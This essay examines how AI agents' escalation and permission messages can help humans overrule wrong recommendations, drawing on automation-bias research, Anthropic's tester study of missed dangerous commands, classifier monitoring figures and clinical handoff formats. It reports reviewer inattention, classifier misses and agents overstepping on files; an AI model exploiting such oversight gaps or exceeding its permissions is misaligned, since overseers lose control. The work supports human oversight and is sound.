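# Designing AI escalation messages that make it easy for a human to overrule

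## Escalation messages and how to tell whether one works

An escalation message is what an AI system sends when it stops to ask a person to make or confirm a decision. The practice has spread with AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's databases. An agent can do most of such a task unattended, but its designers usually want a human to decide on steps that are costly, permanent or dependent on facts the agent lacks. The message nearly always includes a recommendation. The human can accept it or overrule it, either by rejecting it or by choosing another option.

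Regulators and customers both consider this arrangement important. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission) requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to disregard, override or reverse the output. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports a survey for the software company SAP in which 95% of workshop participants said that a human must always confirm before an agent makes a critical business decision.

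The right to overrule does little good if people seldom use it or use it on the wrong cases. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is overruling a right one. It is easy to reduce one by increasing the other. For example, a message full of warnings will make people overrule more recommendations, whether right or wrong. A designer wants to improve discrimination, which is how well readers tell wrong recommendations from right ones, rather than how often they overrule.

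### Prompts, alerts and reports

An escalation message gives a person a choice to make, along with whatever they need to make it. A permission prompt only requests approval for one particular action, typically one command. An alert reports a condition, such as a disk that is 95% full, and the person has to work out whether it calls for a decision. A progress report describes what the agent has done so far and requires no response.

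Amazon's Bedrock Agents already makes this distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes one mechanism for simple approval of a proposed action and another, "return of control", for when the human must change the parameters or add context before anything runs. Agents also stop on their own fairly often. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, pauses for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupt it, according to figures quoted by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*.

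The boundary between permission prompts and escalation messages is blurry in practice, because a prompt with enough context becomes an escalation message. Most prompts have very little context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs on the market and concludes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user more or less guessing, while the raw text of a command lets technical users judge the action but usually not anyone else. File edits and whole plans come with richer formats, such as a preview of changed lines or a plan in ordinary language, but the per-command approvals that dominate real use get a single line.

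Attaching a progress report to the request does not ensure that the reader will notice the agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Users could read a long display of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, but they still missed small errors that had large effects.

### The storage example

Take a company whose disk will fill in about nine hours. When it does, orders halt. The company's AI agent recommends deleting old log archives to make room. Nobody can undo that deletion, and the agent does not know whether a lawsuit requires the company to keep the logs. Call this the storage example; it recurs throughout. A typical agent today might send the person on duty this:

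> Delete archived logs to free space? Approve / Deny

The message leaves out almost everything the reader needs to make the decision. It does not mention the nine hours or the halted orders, so the reader cannot judge how urgent the request is or whether there is time to ask a colleague. The word "delete" suggests permanence without stating it, and many systems keep deleted files for a month. The message also omits the lawsuit, which is a key uncertainty (something the AI does not know that could change which option is best). It gives no case against (the strongest honest argument that the AI's recommendation is wrong) and no live alternative (another option that a reasonable person with the same facts might choose). The reader may take "Deny" to mean "leave things as they are" without realizing that orders would then stop tonight.

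Approving might still be right if no lawsuit involves the logs. But a reader who presses Approve without thinking would be right only by luck, because the bare message gives them no way to tell whether deleting the logs would be sensible or disastrous.

Messages like this do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and traced 31 of them partly to uninformative approvals, in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt asked the user to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Another 80 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that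 vendors could show in the prompt whether an action is recoverable. Including this would improve the storage message considerably.

### Automation bias

Even if the message contains the facts, people might follow the recommendation without weighing them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, takes the standard definition from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers both omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. The wording of an escalation message mainly affects commission errors, since it cannot help with a decision that the agent never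 escalated.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes the classic experiment. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator to track a target, watch gauges and respond to events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but the gauges never did. The aid gave six directives that the gauges contradicted, and the students obeyed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student resisted all six. The aid also stayed silent during six other events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same results as percentages. Students obeyed 65% of the false directives, and they missed 41% of the unannounced events with the aid and 3% without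 it.

The aided students in this study did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students, so the experiment is a poor argument for taking the aid away. The aided students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%, yet they followed it even when their own gauges contradicted it. Telling readers to be sceptical may therefore help less than one would hope. Aviation Today describes a similar mismatch among professional pilots in a simulator. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

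The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller but still large among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

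Training in AI has not removed it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases, with the option of consulting an AI's suggestions. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Doctors given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions (a gap of 14 points after adjustment). Both of these medical studies included far more wrong advice than a tolerable product would give, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice. Rarer errors might well be harder to catch, because readers would have more reason to trust the advice.

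### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person receives more requests for approval. It develops over many messages, whereas automation bias can occur with the first. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described growing less careful over time, clicking through prompts that looked familiar and skipping review under deadline pressure. The paper reasonably infers that a long run of approvals may reflect habit or hurry, and that a vendor should not read it as growing trust.

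If a reviewer's attention is limited, even harmless requests reduce what is left for the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that escalates five hundred. In the paper's model, the busier guard has the worse outcome, although most people would call it safer. Its routine requests use up the attention that the one dangerous action needed. This result comes from a model of a tiring reviewer, not an experiment on people, but the assumption that attention runs out is hard to dispute.

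Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal while reviewing a long, fast stream of steps for safety, so quick, habitual judgement replaces deliberate analysis. The user also sees the agent's proposal before forming a view, and is anchored to it. Over months, people who approve work they no longer do themselves lose the skill needed to spot mistakes in it. The engineer and psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline can reinforce itself if developers treat tired approvals as evidence of success and train on them.

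People learned to be sceptical of search results, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that they won't necessarily adapt to agents in the same way. A search engine returns material for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that is already running. That distinction seems right, but their case for long-term loss of skill relies on early studies and self-reports, and is weaker than their case for fatigue within a working session. Better wording won't fix the problem when a reviewer receives hundreds of messages a day, and many of their remedies lie outside the message: breaks, rotation between tasks, reviewers who gain nothing from approving, and fewer requests.

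### What Anthropic's permission study found

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct test of how people handle approval requests. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as human approval.

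Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so approval never caused anything dangerous to run.)

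The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed six that they caught.

Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use. Users reject 3% of permission prompts. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%. (An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a slightly lower approval rate for prompts, 93% against the newer 97%.)

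The dangerous command was in plain view and the testers were being paid, yet most of them evidently did not read it, or read it without taking it in. The problem was inattention more than missing information, so adding information to the same kind of prompt would not obviously have fixed it. The storage example is even harder because the danger lies in a lawsuit that the command doesn't mention, so even a perfectly attentive reader of the bare message would miss it.

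The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that a high approval rate isn't a fixed trait of the user, since people who readily approve commands will push back on a plan. Plans arrive less often than commands, at a natural pause before the work starts, and they are written in ordinary language at a level where the user has opinions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers (12 of them at the researchers' own company) and found that the developers put real effort into working out the plan with the agent.

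Presentation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, while a plan offers many more things to disagree with. Rejecting a plan may also just mean "nearly, but do the tests first". Nobody isolated the effect of form by showing the same decision to some users as a command and to others as a plan. The decline from 17% to 5% also needs careful interpretation, since Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

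The study's main limitation is that it tested only terse prompts. No testers saw a message with reasons, uncertainties or alternatives, so the 13.6% applies only to the bare storage message, and we don't know how a better one would do. The publisher also had an interest in the outcome because it was announcing the product that replaces the prompts. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the conclusion that constant approvals do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

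Automated checks of this kind change which decisions reach people. Auto mode falls back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. If the industry continues this way, people will receive fewer but harder requests, and the message accompanying each will matter more.

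### Counting the right overrules and the wrong ones

Anthropic's 3% and 39% are overrule rates, and we can infer very little about quality from an overrule rate alone. Each message has one of four outcomes.

| | Reader accepts | Reader overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |

The overrule rate adds up the right-hand column without separating rejections of wrong recommendations from rejections of right ones. A rate of 3% would be excellent if people rejected exactly the 3% of recommendations that were wrong, but dreadful if they rejected 3% at random. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that come out right, is less crude but has a related fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models did the overseeing, explains that accuracy can change because the overseer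 has become better at telling sound work from flawed work, or because it has become more suspicious of everything. The two causes call for opposite responses from a designer.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, keeps them apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to human oversight of AI. Two proportions are enough. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the reader overrules, and F the share of right recommendations that the reader overrules. Discrimination is then

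$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The picture behind the formula is that every message leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion, and that wrong recommendations leave more of it on average. The reader overrules whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. The quantity d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how far apart the two averages lie, in units of the ordinary spread. If the reader overrules wrong and right recommendations equally often, d′ is zero.

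The threshold has its own measure, the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A high c means that the reader has to be very suspicious before overruling.

Suppose a company sends 1,000 escalation messages of the storage kind, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. It tries three versions of the message. The numbers are invented, though version A resembles what Anthropic saw with terse prompts, where people caught about 14% of bad requests and refused about 3% of all requests.

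| Message | Wrong ones overruled (of 100) | Right ones overruled (of 900) | Overrule rate | d′ | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 18 | 3.2% | 0.97 | 104 | 878 |
| B | 40 | 360 | 40% | 0 | 420 | 960 |
| C | 40 | 27 | 6.7% | 1.63 | 87 | 627 |

For message A, H is 0.14 and F is 18/900, or 0.02, which gives d′ = −1.08 + 2.05 = 0.97. Readers of message B reject 40% of the wrong recommendations and 40% of the right ones, which is no better than chance. Somebody who judged by the overrule rate would still pick B, because it produces by far the most overruling. Readers of message C catch exactly as many errors as readers of B, but they reject only 27 right recommendations, compared with 360 for B.

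The cost columns count each wrongly overruled recommendation as 1. Under equal costs, each wrongly accepted one also counts as 1, so message A's total is 86 + 18 = 104. Approving everything without review would total 100, and only message C does better than that. Under equal costs, the readers of message A do slightly more harm than good, even though they can to some extent tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

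In the last column, accepting a wrong recommendation counts as ten times as bad as overruling a right one. That ratio might suit the storage example if destroying evidence in a lawsuit is far worse than halting orders for a while. The total harm from approving everything is now 1,000, and all three messages reduce it. Message B still does worse than simply overruling everything, which totals 900.

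Discrimination is not the whole story, because the threshold matters too, and the best place for it depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard rule. If correct decisions count as zero, the reader should overrule once the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share right}}{\text{share wrong}} \times \frac{\text{cost of overruling a right one}}{\text{cost of accepting a wrong one}}$$

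With one recommendation in ten wrong and equal costs, β* is 9, and the reader should overrule only on strong evidence. With costs of ten to one it drops to 0.9, and a mild suspicion is enough. If the bell-curve picture holds, readers of message C who moved their threshold to match would catch about 81 errors instead of 40, at the price of about 204 good recommendations, and the total cost would fall from 627 to about 394. Readers of message A who did the same would reach about 593, which is better than C's readers manage with the threshold they have. So a message has two jobs when the stakes are high: to help readers see the difference, and to make clear how little doubt should suffice. (The sums leave out the reader's own time, and the effort of replying can hold people back from overruling even when they have doubts.)

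A recommendation can shift people's threshold without measurably changing their discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a certain theme was present. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Every version with a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before they declared a theme present, while exploring without a recommendation did not. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this effect. A "hit" in that study meant finding a theme, not catching the AI in an error, so the numbers do not transfer directly to overruling.

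Being ready to accept the AI's advice is not always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in the same terms and finds that leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the human, but can hurt it when the human is more accurate.

### Getting the numbers in practice

Computing d′ requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and nobody knows that when the decision is made. Sometimes people find out later, as when the company's lawyers discover that the logs are gone. Often they never do, especially for recommendations that people overruled. People also disagree about what counts as wrong. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

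One way round this is to plant errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations insert known mistakes, which they call canaries, into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The company in the storage example could send a recommendation to delete archives that a legal notice plainly covers, and make sure that approving it deletes nothing. Anthropic's tester study also planted errors. Planted errors give the evaluator H. To get F, the evaluator also needs recommendations known to be right, and a count of how many of them reviewers overruled. Anthropic's tester study reports only catches, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. Anthropic's earlier article gives both error rates for its classifier. An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring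 reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully.

If a reader faces ten planted errors and catches none, H is zero and z(H) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of opportunities, so that 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5/11, or about 0.045. This makes z(H) finite, but an estimate from so few planted errors is still imprecise. Out of ten, readers would catch about one with message A from the table and about four with message C, a difference that luck could easily produce.

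A new message format may work in its first week because it is new. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) divide the total effect of a decision aid into its effect on a first-time user and the further change from repeated use, which they call habituation. The two can have opposite signs. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with the problem. That omission looks serious for escalation messages, given how far the catch rate fell within single sessions of Anthropic's study.

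Readers' own reports of how well they checked are much easier to collect, but they can be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent and rate their confidence. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed all the visible tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed, and were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Counting clicks and keystrokes would not have identified the careful checkers, because people who found the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing. They also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Participants caught half of the silent defects right after a task in which the agent had failed visibly, but only one of 11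 when there was a correct task in between. The numbers are small, but testing a message shortly after its readers have seen the AI fail will probably make the message look more effective than it is.

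## What clinical handoff protocols contribute

Hospitals have worked for more than twenty years on a problem much like the agent's. Someone who knows a case has a minute or two to pass it to someone else, who will make the decision or take over the care. Many hospitals now tell their staff what to include and in what order, and the two dominant formats are SBAR and I-PASS. An agent could easily adopt either one, but it is less clear that they would help anyone overrule the agent, because hospitals adopted them to prevent information from getting lost, not to help people reject bad advice.

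### SBAR

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The US Navy developed it for nuclear submarines. In 2002, the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente introduced it in Colorado to its rapid response teams, which treat hospital patients who suddenly get worse. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the four parts with a phone call to a doctor.

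The caller begins with the situation: Mr Lakewood is having trouble breathing. The background is the history the doctor needs. He is 54, has chronic lung disease and has been getting worse. The assessment combines what the caller has observed with what they think it means. There are no breath sounds on the right side of his chest, so he may have a collapsed lung. The recommendation is that the doctor come right now, and that Mr Lakewood probably needs a chest tube.

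The last slot, the recommendation, is the main reason for the format. Shahid and Thomas report in *Situation, Background, Assessment, Recommendation (SBAR) Communication Tool for Handoff in Health Care* that most communication about patient care in hospitals is between nurses and physicians. Nurses can find it intimidating to tell a doctor what to do, and may hint instead. Müller and colleagues explain that SBAR lowers this inhibition by encouraging the junior person to give a personal assessment and a suggestion.

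In SBAR form, the storage message might look like this:

> **Situation:** The disk will fill in about nine hours, which will halt orders.
> **Background:** Old log archives take up much of the disk. Deleting them is permanent.
> **Assessment:** Deleting the archives would free enough space to keep orders running.
> **Recommendation:** I would delete the archives tonight.

This is much better than "Delete archived logs to free space?" because the reader learns the deadline, what happens if nobody acts, and that the deletion can't be undone. But the message is complete SBAR even though it omits the lawsuit. A conscientious sender could mention the lawsuit under background or assessment, but SBAR has no slot reserved for what the sender does not know.

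### I-PASS

I-PASS is a longer format that paediatricians designed for shift changes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. Severity is a one-word grade: "stable", "unstable", or "watcher" for a patient at risk of getting worse. Shahian points out in a journal editorial, *I-PASS handover system*, that doctors often covered the first three parts before I-PASS, but in no fixed order. The last two were new to most hospitals.

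A contingency plan takes the form "if X happens, do Y". The sender anticipates a problem and plans the response while there is time to think, so the receiver doesn't have to do it in the middle of the night. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) gives an example. If the sender writes only that an abdominal scan is pending, the next team has to work out why it was ordered. A better note explains that the scan is meant to rule out an infected, obstructed kidney, and that the team should call urology if it shows a blockage.

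Synthesis by receiver means the person taking over briefly restates the case and then asks questions. Pilots, soldiers and nuclear operators do this routinely with critical messages, but Shahian describes it as quite uncommon in health care outside I-PASS, except perhaps for confirming spoken orders.

Here is the storage message again:

> **Illness severity:** This is a "watcher" case. Orders are running normally but will stop in about nine hours, when the disk fills.
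> **Patient summary:** Old log archives take up much of the disk. I recommend deleting them, which is permanent.
> **Action list:** Could you ask the legal team whether any lawsuit requires us to keep the logs, then decide whether I should delete them?
> **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** I don't know whether there is such a lawsuit. If there is, we must keep the logs. If the legal team hasn't answered with three hours left, I suggest phoning the head of operations.
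> **Synthesis by receiver:** I will wait for you to reply with your decision and reasons before I act.

The message now has a natural place to mention the lawsuit. The line about not approving the deletion also works as a reversal condition, a checkable fact that would change the AI's recommendation. The line about the head of operations guards against the reader asking the right question, getting no answer and letting the deadline pass.

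The final line replaces the Approve button with a sentence the reader has to write. Someone who starts typing "delete them, because legal says no lawsuit covers them" will notice if they never asked legal, which they might miss if they only had to press Approve.

I would still be careful with read-backs. They check only that the receiver has understood the message, and a doctor can accurately restate a wrong diagnosis. If the agent itself checks the reply, it may push a sceptical reader back towards its own account. A reader who has to write a read-back forty times a day will also soon start pasting it, so it makes sense to reserve read-backs for decisions like this one, where a mistake is permanent.

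### Whether the formats reduce harm

The evidence for SBAR is weaker than its popularity suggests. Müller and colleagues found 11 studies that measured harm to patients, eight of which only compared the periods before and after SBAR was introduced. The studies tracked 26 outcomes. Eight improved significantly, six did not change significantly and one got worse. For the other 11, researchers reported an improvement but no statistical test. The reviewers rated nine of the 11 studies as weak. They describe the evidence as "moderate" in their abstract but as low quality in their discussion, and the second description seems more accurate.

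The results were best for phone calls from nurses to doctors. In a before-and-after study by De Meester and colleagues, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 hospital admissions, while admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8. The pattern fits nurses' warnings getting patients help sooner, although other changes in the hospital could have contributed. The only study the reviewers rated as strong was a randomised trial in nursing homes. When nurses used SBAR on the phone, patients on the blood thinner warfarin spent slightly more time in the target range but did not have significantly fewer drug-related injuries.

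Staff may also not use SBAR as intended. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a 2021 review by Lo and colleagues of 28 studies on this question. People's use of the format improved greatly only in classrooms. In clinical settings, the improvements were small to moderate. Ten of the studies measured patient outcomes, but none of these also measured whether staff followed the format or communicated more clearly, so we can't tell whether patients did better where staff used SBAR properly.

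I-PASS has been tested in larger studies. In the best-known, Starmer and colleagues (2014) compared nine paediatric training programmes before and after they introduced it. Nurses searched medical records, incident reports and junior doctors' daily reports for mistakes, and independent physicians classified what they found. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to patients) by 30%. The time spent on each patient's handover did not change significantly. The table compares this study with its smaller predecessor and a later trial in Argentina.

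| Study | Design | Measure | Without the programme | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wards in Boston, 2013 | Before and after, 1,255 admissions | Medical errors per 100 admissions | 33.8 | 18.3 |
| Nine programmes, 2014 | Before and after, 10,740 admissions | Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Nine programmes, 2014 | Same | Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
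| Six Argentine intensive care units, 2018–19 | Stepped-wedge randomised trial | Preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | 60.4 | 60.4 |

The 2014 figure is an average, and results varied by site. Three of the nine sites had no significant reduction in errors, and one recorded more errors than before. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of I-PASS from that of anything else that improved in the meantime.

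Jorro-Barón and colleagues in Argentina used a design that handles this better, a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit starts without the programme and switches to it at a randomly assigned time, so that at most points some units have it and others don't. Doctors in the six children's units followed the format, and handovers of individual patients grew from about 6.0 to 7.3 minutes. Preventable harm did not change. The margin of error runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a modest benefit is still possible, but a reduction as large as the 30% reported in 2014 falls just outside it. Another stepped-wedge trial, by Parent and colleagues in eight American intensive care units, had a similar result. Doctors felt unprepared for their shift because of a poor handoff less often (7.2% of handoffs, down from 10.2%), but patients spent no less time in intensive care or on ventilators.

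Shahian still considers the evidence for I-PASS overwhelming. He argues that intensive care units are already careful, that units waiting their turn in such a trial may start improving early, and that communication is only one of many things that affect a patient. These are fair explanations of how a trial could miss a real benefit, but they could also be true if there were no benefit.

AHRQ rates the certainty of the evidence as low for SBAR and moderate for I-PASS. The reviewers started I-PASS at low too, because of the study designs, and raised it partly because they found the theory convincing and similar measures have worked in fields such as air travel. The moderate rating therefore depends a good deal on plausibility. The reviewers also acknowledge that almost all the favourable evidence on patients comes from the people who developed I-PASS, and that neither randomised trial found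 a significant effect on patients' outcomes. For a designer who wants to copy the format, I-PASS is a sensible idea with some support.

### Training and the format itself

Even where I-PASS worked, it is hard to know how much the five headings contributed. The 2014 programme also included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer module, training for senior doctors, observers who watched handoffs and gave feedback, and a campaign to change the hospitals' culture. Any of these could have reduced errors by itself, if only by persuading people that handoffs matter.

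The 2013 study in Boston adds to the doubt. Shahian counts it as the first study of I-PASS, but AHRQ explains that the doctors used SIGNOUT?, an earlier checklist with different headings. The study also moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged separate handoffs into one team meeting. Errors fell by 46%, twice the reduction that I-PASS achieved the following year. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which checklist is better, but I-PASS's particular headings were evidently not essential to reducing errors.

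A randomised trial in seven German intensive care wards came close to testing SBAR without the training. Doctors used an extended version of the format on a tablet, with only brief instructions. In the comparison periods, the tablet showed a checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance, so any difference could not be due simply to having a checklist. Among 1,038 admissions, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or returns to intensive care. Accounts of one other measure, organ failure in the first 24 hours, conflict. AHRQ's report says patients did better with SBAR, while *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same review, says they did worse. I would not rely on that result either way. The trial was a pilot, and death rates are a crude measure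 of a checklist's effect, but it gives no sign that SBAR's headings do much on their own.

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an American hospital that tried I-PASS without the full programme. Staff used the written tool only 45% of the time and abandoned it when the pilot ended, even though 79% of survey respondents were satisfied with handoffs during the pilot. In interviews, doctors objected to filling in a form for every patient. They wanted detail about the patients who might get worse, and preferred the hospital's chat system because they could see that the other person had received the message.

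An agent can fill in every slot every time without getting bored. But the hospital programmes trained receivers as well as senders, since everyone on a rota is both. A company that programs its agent to write I-PASS messages has trained only the sender. The people who read them have had no role-play and no practice at restating a case, and nobody checks whether they ask questions.

A handoff can also have every field filled in and still be inaccurate. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 written handoffs. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements appeared significantly more often, but rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that they could measure whether an element was present but not whether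 it was accurate. They also found that doctors wrote fewer contingency plans over time, perhaps because most of their patients were stable and had little that could go wrong. Omitting the plans in such cases is reasonable, because "If X, do Y" is useful only when X might really happen. An agent that invents a contingency for every routine request will teach its readers to skip that line.

### Getting heard and being checked

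SBAR was meant to stop doctors from ignoring recommendations. A nurse who sees a patient getting worse may not state the concern forcefully enough, or may state it clearly to a doctor who does not listen, and the format helps with both problems. An AI agent is in nearly the opposite position. It needs little help getting its recommendations accepted, because most testers in Anthropic's permission study approved even an obviously dangerous command.

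This explains why SBAR has no slot for the case against the recommendation, or for options the sender considered and rejected. Nobody in the call about Mr Lakewood lists other possible causes of his breathlessness. Adding doubts would obscure the request when the danger is that the doctor won't come, but leaving them out is a serious flaw when the danger is that the reader will agree too easily. The SBAR version of the storage message reads as if someone has thought the matter through, and I suspect it would win more approvals than the bare prompt whether or not a lawsuit covers the logs. In signal detection terms, it might raise the reader's threshold for overruling without improving discrimination.

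The hospital studies can't show whether a handoff format makes it easier to overrule a wrong recommendation, because they measured errors and harm to patients. Apparently none recorded how often receivers rejected wrong recommendations or right ones. If nurses' advice is usually good, a format could reduce harm in a hospital just by getting that advice followed more often.

The caller's recommendation also leads to an independent check, while the agent's leads only to a click. The caller first asked the doctor to come and see Mr Lakewood, so the doctor will listen to his chest and form an opinion before anyone inserts a tube. To copy this feature of SBAR, the agent should first recommend that the reader look at something, such as the company's list of records that it must keep for lawsuits, and only then ask for a decision about the deletion.

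The fixed order is also worth keeping, even if the slots need to change. Müller and colleagues mention that sender and receiver share a mental model of the message, so the receiver knows what should come next. If every escalation message had a line for what the agent does not know, readers would come to expect it and notice when it was blank.

### How clinicians hide uncertainty

Giving uncertainty its own line matters because people handing over a case tend to hint at their doubts instead of stating them. For *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students* (2023), Harendza, Bacher and colleagues filmed 87 final-year students handing over simulated patients to one another. They divided the conversations into 6,358 pieces of reasoning and looked for words that weaken a claim, such as "maybe" and "probably", or strengthen it, such as "definitely".

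The students strengthened reports of what they had done or found more often than they weakened them, but did the reverse with proposals about what to do next. Their doubt therefore appeared mostly in the part of the handover that the receiver would act on, in small words that are easy to overlook. The study did not test whether receivers overlooked them.

Harendza and colleagues attribute the habit to medical training, where students learn to value correct answers and fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. An agent's messages can contain the same small words, even though it has no career to protect. If an agent writes "The archives should be safe to delete", the word "should" only hints at doubt, but if it writes "I have not been able to check whether a lawsuit covers the archives", the reader knows what to check.

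### Diagnoses that carry over from the sender

If the receiver misses the sender's doubt, a guess can come to be treated as fact. Kshatri calls this diagnostic momentum. An emergency doctor has to write something on the admission form, so a patient with stomach pain goes to the ward with "gastritis". The next team treats gastritis, though the patient may be having a heart attack. Each further handover makes the label look more certain, even though nobody has added evidence.

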